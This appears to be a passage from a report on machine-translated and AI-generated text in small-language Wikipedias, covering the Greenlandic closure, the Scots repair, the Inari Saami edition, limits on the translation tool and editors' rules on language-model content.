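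2. Save a dated copy of the collection before changing anything. Software and people will both reject some good texts, and somebody may need to restore them.

3. Collect the evidence that already exists. Texts with a known author, transcripts with a surviving recording and books printed before translation software covered the language are the safest. Content Translation tags, plug-in traces and long runs of near-identical pages are reasons to look more closely.

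4. Run a word check on the rest, and a detector only if someone has tested it in the language. Set the limits using trusted texts of similar length, from more than one dialect and in every script the collection uses. The results should decide what the speaker reads first, not what the archive deletes.

5. Have the speaker read 60 texts chosen at random, including ones that no program flagged. This takes ten hours. If 5% of the collection were bad, a sample of 60 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no bad texts, so a clean sample is fairly good news. If the speaker finds 20 bad ones, about a third of the collection probably needs work, and the archive should warn users straight away.

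6. Spend the other 30 hours where a mistake would do the most harm. Dictionary entries, school materials, health advice and sentences for testing language models should come before articles about distant villages. A University of Edinburgh checklist for translated Wikipedia articles asks, among other things, whether the text reads naturally and whether the tool has misaligned any paragraphs. The speaker should also check that the words mean what they are supposed to mean. Before the archive removes anything for odd vocabulary, someone who knows the relevant dialect should see it.

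7. Publish the results with the collection, including the date, the speaker's dialect and the number of texts that nobody has read. Mark each text as "written by a speaker", "machine translation corrected by a speaker", "unreviewed machine text" or "origin unknown". A school could then use only the texts that a speaker has written or corrected, while a developer could decide whether to train on the others.

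## Should a contaminated Wikipedia be repaired, restricted or closed?

Repair can work when enough fluent speakers are willing to do the work, as the Scots Wikipedia has partly shown. If none are, closing the edition is probably better than leaving nonsense online in the language's name. Restrictions on machine translation should come before repair or closure, because they keep out new bad text without anyone having to read the old text. But nearly all existing restrictions depend on active editors, and the most contaminated editions have hardly any editors.

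### How the Greenlandic edition closed

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took charge of the Greenlandic Wikipedia in about 2021 and began by deleting nearly everything. Before that, it had about 1,500 articles, and MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of them. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Zeba notes for Eurac Research that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders.

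He then looked for Greenlanders to write new articles, but the search failed, and machine-made text kept arriving. Eventually he asked Wikimedia to close the edition. The decision belonged to the Language Committee, a group of linguists and volunteer editors that also approves new editions. One of its members accepted the proposal on 12 September 2025. MF-W's comment in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives these reasons:

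- Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in twenty years.
- The edition had hardly grown in five years.
- Most articles were short or unintelligible.
- Translation software, including Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.
- People in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude to the project.

The remaining articles were to go to the Incubator, a site where people build new Wikipedias before they launch.

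The dominance of Danish may help explain why so few Greenlanders took part. Eurac Research describes Danish as the main working language of Greenland's administration, where many of the more educated staff don't speak Greenlandic. Greenlanders who write reports and reference material for a living may be more used to writing in Danish.

### Was closing it the right decision?

There are reasonable arguments against closure. Closure leaves an official language without a Wikipedia when the University of Greenland already has too few teaching materials in Greenlandic. A speaker who might have corrected one article on the live site now has to find the Incubator first. Wikimedia could also have tried a milder measure, such as keeping the best articles online and letting only approved speakers edit them.

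The argument about losing future contributors is weak, since the live site attracted only one or two Greenlanders in two decades. Locking the edition is a better idea, and the committee didn't explain in its comment why that wasn't an option. But somebody would still have had to choose the good articles and answer complaints about them, and Wehr was the only active administrator (an editor who can delete pages).

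The comment cites no source for its claim of a negative attitude in Greenland. A survey of Greenlandic speakers would have been better evidence, especially as the committee doesn't represent them. Still, the other reasons seem strong enough without this claim.

There don't seem to be any reports of Greenlanders restarting the project since then. An edition can leave the Incubator, but it may take a long time. The Wikipedia in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, became an official site in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), it had been dormant for many of those years until a group revived it by recruiting and training people. Anyone who wants to revive the Greenlandic edition will first have to sort through the old articles, most of which the committee considered short or unintelligible.

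Closure also can't recall text that developers have already copied. But it does keep other developers from downloading more nonsense, and it keeps learners from finding the pages and mistaking them for real Greenlandic.

### How far has the Scots repair come?

The Scots Wikipedia had far more bad text than the Greenlandic one, but it stayed open. By August 2020 the American teenager who didn't speak Scots had created nearly 23,000 articles, more than a third of the edition. Its reputation was poor even before that. In 2008 the literary editor of a Scottish newspaper said that at its worst it was a parody, and by 2014 somebody had proposed closing it, mistakenly believing it was a practical joke.

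After newspapers reported the story, Scots speakers and editors from other Wikipedias reviewed the articles and deleted most of the teenager's work. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and had 34,043 in late November 2026.

Correcting 23,000 articles at an hour each would have taken one person more than eleven years of full-time work. Deleting them was much faster, and because one account had created them all, editors could get a list from the site's records. In the Greenlandic edition, many people had added the bad text, so somebody who knew the language had to look for it.

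The article counts are a poor measure of the quality of the remaining Scots. They show that a lot of text has gone and that deletions have outnumbered new articles since 2021. But no one seems to have published a check in which fluent speakers read a random sample of articles. Reading 200 articles at ten minutes each would take less than a week and would be much more informative than the counts.

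Scots had several advantages that Greenlandic lacked. About 1.5 million people in Scotland say they speak it, and English speakers can read enough of it to follow a discussion of an article's errors. The newspaper stories brought in volunteers. Michael Dempster, director of the Scots Language Centre, contacted the Wikimedia Foundation about building on the existing site, which he thought could become a good online focus for the language. But the edition has only three administrators, so the repair could stall if they lose interest.

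### Why the Inari Saami edition works

Inari Saami has only a few hundred speakers, yet its Wikipedia is in much better condition than the Greenlandic one was. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the Inari Saami Wikipedia had 6,400 articles, all copy-edited by fluent speakers, and that schools used it. Greenlandic has more than a hundred times as many speakers, so the number of speakers can't explain the difference in quality.

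The edition started with people who could write the language. Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020) describes seven or eight contributors in a small community where everyone knows each other. One of them, Fabrizio Brecciaroli, joined in February 2020 and wrote something every day. The Language Committee approved the edition that October. If most of the 6,400 articles date from after Brecciaroli joined, the group added about three a day, which is slow enough for someone to check each one.

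They also knew that schoolchildren would read it. No children spoke Inari Saami in the mid-1990s, but by 2020 there were three language nests (nurseries where staff speak only Inari Saami), and children could attend primary school in the language. Brecciaroli says a strong reason for starting the Wikipedia was to give those children somewhere to look things up for school projects.

Schools have since begun to help write the edition. According to two comments from 2022 on the Wikimedia Norge page, two to four young people had been hired in each of the last few summers to write articles. Pupils and students also worked on the edition during the year, and teachers had begun to ask for articles they would need in class. A teacher who has asked for an article is likely to read it and will notice if it makes no sense.

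The Inari Saami case is better evidence about how to start an edition than how to rescue one, because its editors never had thousands of bad pages to remove. Not every community could copy it, since one without schools in its language or paid language workers would have trouble finding writers and readers.

### Limits on the translation tool

The least drastic restriction is to make Content Translation block drafts that the user has barely changed. Its original default blocked publication only when more than 99% of the text was unmodified, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, so a user could publish a 1,000-word translation after changing ten words.

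Developers later proposed a somewhat stricter system on Wikimedia Phabricator, with settings that each community could adjust. The default rules would be:

- **Over 95% unmodified:** the user can't publish.
- **85% to 95%:** the user gets a warning, and the tool tags the published article for others to review.
- **After a deletion:** a user who has had a translation deleted in the past 30 days has to get below 85%.

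With these settings, changing 50 words of a 1,000-word article would be enough to publish it.

Users could also mark a paragraph as reviewed, which would take five percentage points off its unmodified share. This is sensible when the translation is good and a careful speaker has little to change, but a user who can't read the language can also mark it as reviewed. The penalty for deletions works only if somebody deletes bad translations, so in an edition with no active administrator, a user could publish a hundred of them and never face the stricter limit.

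Communities with active editors can ask for tighter restrictions. Indonesian editors decided to remove machine translation from the Content Translation tool altogether, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Remove Machine Translation from Content Translation on Indonesian Wikipedia*. The developers offered to try stricter limits first. One, described on Phabricator, blocked any translation with more than 30% unmodified text. The developers warned against a much lower threshold because names, references and short headings often should stay as they are. A related ticket proposed limiting the tool to experienced users on the Vietnamese edition.

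The Indonesian and Vietnamese Wikipedias both have enough editors to notice a problem, discuss it and ask the developers for help. If an edition has only one or two editors, they can ask too, but they may easily never get round to it.

### What the deletion figures show

Mass deletion is the usual remedy once bad text is online. Neisler and Velaga's *Deletion statistics comparison* (2024), an analysis for Wikimedia, counts how many new articles editors deleted each quarter. Across all editions, editors deleted articles made with Content Translation less often than other new articles, but the pattern was very different in some small editions.

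| Edition and period | Content Translation articles deleted | Other new articles deleted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inuktitut, January–March 2023 | 202 of 202 | 20 of 44 |
| Inuktitut, April–June 2023 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 12 |
| Cree, January–March 2023 | 36 of 36 | 19 of 24 |
| Tibetan, January–March 2023 | 15 of 17 | 6 of 98 |
| Swahili, April–June 2024 | 6 of 21 | 47 of 2,591 |
| Uzbek, April–June 2024 | 2,036 of 15,340 | 861 of 31,189 |
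| All editions, April–June 2024 | 4.7% | 11.5% |

In early 2023, people used the tool to create more than four-fifths of the new articles in the Inuktitut Wikipedia, and all of those articles were later deleted. The overall average does not show this, because 202 articles hardly affect a total that covers every language.

The counts don't include the reasons for deletion, so some articles may have been deleted for copyright problems or because they were too short. They also leave out editions where people made 15 or fewer articles with the tool in a quarter, which would exclude many of the least active ones.

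Somebody was evidently monitoring the Inuktitut edition in 2023, but two years later MIT Technology Review still found machine translation in most of its longer pages. These may have been older articles, or translations that people had pasted in from elsewhere. Either way, deleting three months' worth of new articles didn't solve the problem, and whoever deleted them would have to keep checking for more.

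In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's editors gave administrators the power to delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports. A small edition could adopt a similar rule and would probably benefit more from it, since a week of discussion among people who can't read the article achieves very little. But an administrator who doesn't know the language might also delete good work. A speaker should therefore check at least a sample before a mass deletion, and the administrator should keep a way to restore the pages.

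### The English Wikipedia's rules on AI text

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. The earlier guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

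Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's two exceptions. Editors may accept a language model's minor corrections to their own writing after checking them, and they may use a model to translate an article from another edition. Allowing translation while prohibiting original text makes some sense, because an editor can compare a translation with the original article.

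Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models refers translators to a separate guideline on LLM-assisted translation, which requires a person skilled in both languages to review the text before it goes into an article. The reviewer must remove anything the software invented and make sure that the cited sources support the translated claims. Until then, an editor may keep the raw translation on a draft page labelled as needing review. The guideline covers every online translation tool unless the editor has confirmed that the tool doesn't use a language model.

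This rule is the closest Wikipedia comes to requiring a speaker's approval before publication, but it applies only to translations into English. Someone who machine-translates an English article into Inuktitut isn't breaking it. The English edition therefore has the strictest rule against publishing bad translations, even though it also has the most people able to spot them.

Small editions could copy the rule. The main benefit for them is that unreviewed translations stay drafts. If outsiders submit 200 translations in three months and the only available speaker has time to check 20, readers get those 20 instead of all 200, as they would now. The main drawback is that good translations may also wait for months, which could discourage their translators. Editors could reduce the delay by letting speakers they know publish directly.

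The rule would still depend on reviewers being honest about their fluency, because Wikipedia doesn't test anyone's Inuktitut. A small community like the Inari Saami one can avoid this problem because its members know each other. Elsewhere, a teacher or language organisation might have to vouch for reviewers.

### When paid translators add invented material

Even the English edition has had trouble keeping invented material out of AI translations. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. In early 2026, editors found that some of its translations contained material that wasn't in the originals. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, a draft about a French noble family cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family, and an article on an 1879 French election gained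 paragraphs whose sources were about unrelated subjects.

Editors decided to sanction OKA's translators individually rather than ban them as a group. A translator who receives four valid warnings within six months about claims that fail a source check will be blocked after the next such error. Other editors can then delete everything that person added, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Volunteers therefore don't have to prove that each article is bad, and the rule would be useful in any edition where one person has added a lot of text.

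Jonathan Zimmermann, who founded OKA, told 404 Media that it pays by the hour, sets no quotas and includes human review in its process. After the dispute, OKA added a second language model to look for differences between each translation and its source. Zimmermann reports in *Ten thousand translated articles*, which he wrote as 7804j, that editors flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles for problems like these. That figure is best read as a minimum, because editors can only flag errors in articles they have checked. Ilyas Lebleu, one of the editors involved, found several errors in a quick check of the first few translations on a list.

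OKA's own figures show that its translators spent 1,068 hours on 119 articles in ten language pairs, or nearly nine hours each. 7804j concludes that nobody should publish the raw output unreviewed. But OKA advertised a job translating 5 to 20 articles a week in up to 40 hours, which leaves two to eight hours for each. The articles in the study may have been longer than usual, or the study may have taken up some of the time. Even so, a translator on that schedule might skip some of the checking. The advertised pay was 397 dollars a month, or about 2.30 dollars an hour for full-time work.

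About half of OKA's articles are in Spanish and Portuguese, where other editors are likely to read them. The same programme in a small language would have fewer qualified translators and hardly anyone to check their work. Catching five errors might take five separate people or visits, so a translator in a quiet edition would probably never reach the limit for a block.

### Who is responsible when there is no community?

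The Wikimedia Foundation told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that each edition's community is responsible for keeping out harmful content, including bad machine translation. There are good reasons for this. The Foundation's staff can't read all of Wikipedia's more than 300 languages, and letting a head office in the United States decide what counts as good Igbo would be hard to reconcile with speakers' authority over their own language.

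However, the position assumes that a community exists to take responsibility. The Greenlandic edition's community was one administrator from Germany, and before Wehr arrived it seems to have included nobody who could read the articles. Outsiders who add text to such an edition become its community by default, and they could vote to keep the translation tool switched on.

Wikimedia looks for a community before it launches an edition. Jon Harald Søby, a member of the Language Committee, told Wikimedia Norge that one of the main criteria is sustained activity from several users, to show that they can build and maintain the site. The Greenlandic and Scots editions never had to pass this test because they predate the Incubator, which opened in 2006. Editions also don't have to pass it again after launch, so one can lose every editor who speaks the language and stay open until somebody proposes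 closing it.

A yearly check would answer much of the objection without putting the Foundation in charge of anyone's language. The Language Committee could check whether an edition still has, say, three active editors who know the language. If it didn't, developers would switch off machine translation in Content Translation and hold new articles as drafts, and speakers could have both restrictions lifted on request. An edition that went several more years without any editors who speak the language would be considered for a move to the Incubator.

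The number three is arbitrary, and a strict limit could do harm. The Fulfulde edition might fail the test in a bad year, even though Abdulkadir corrects articles there every day. Closing the edition would throw away his work. Paying him, or a second Fulfulde speaker to share the job, would be a much better use of the Foundation's money.
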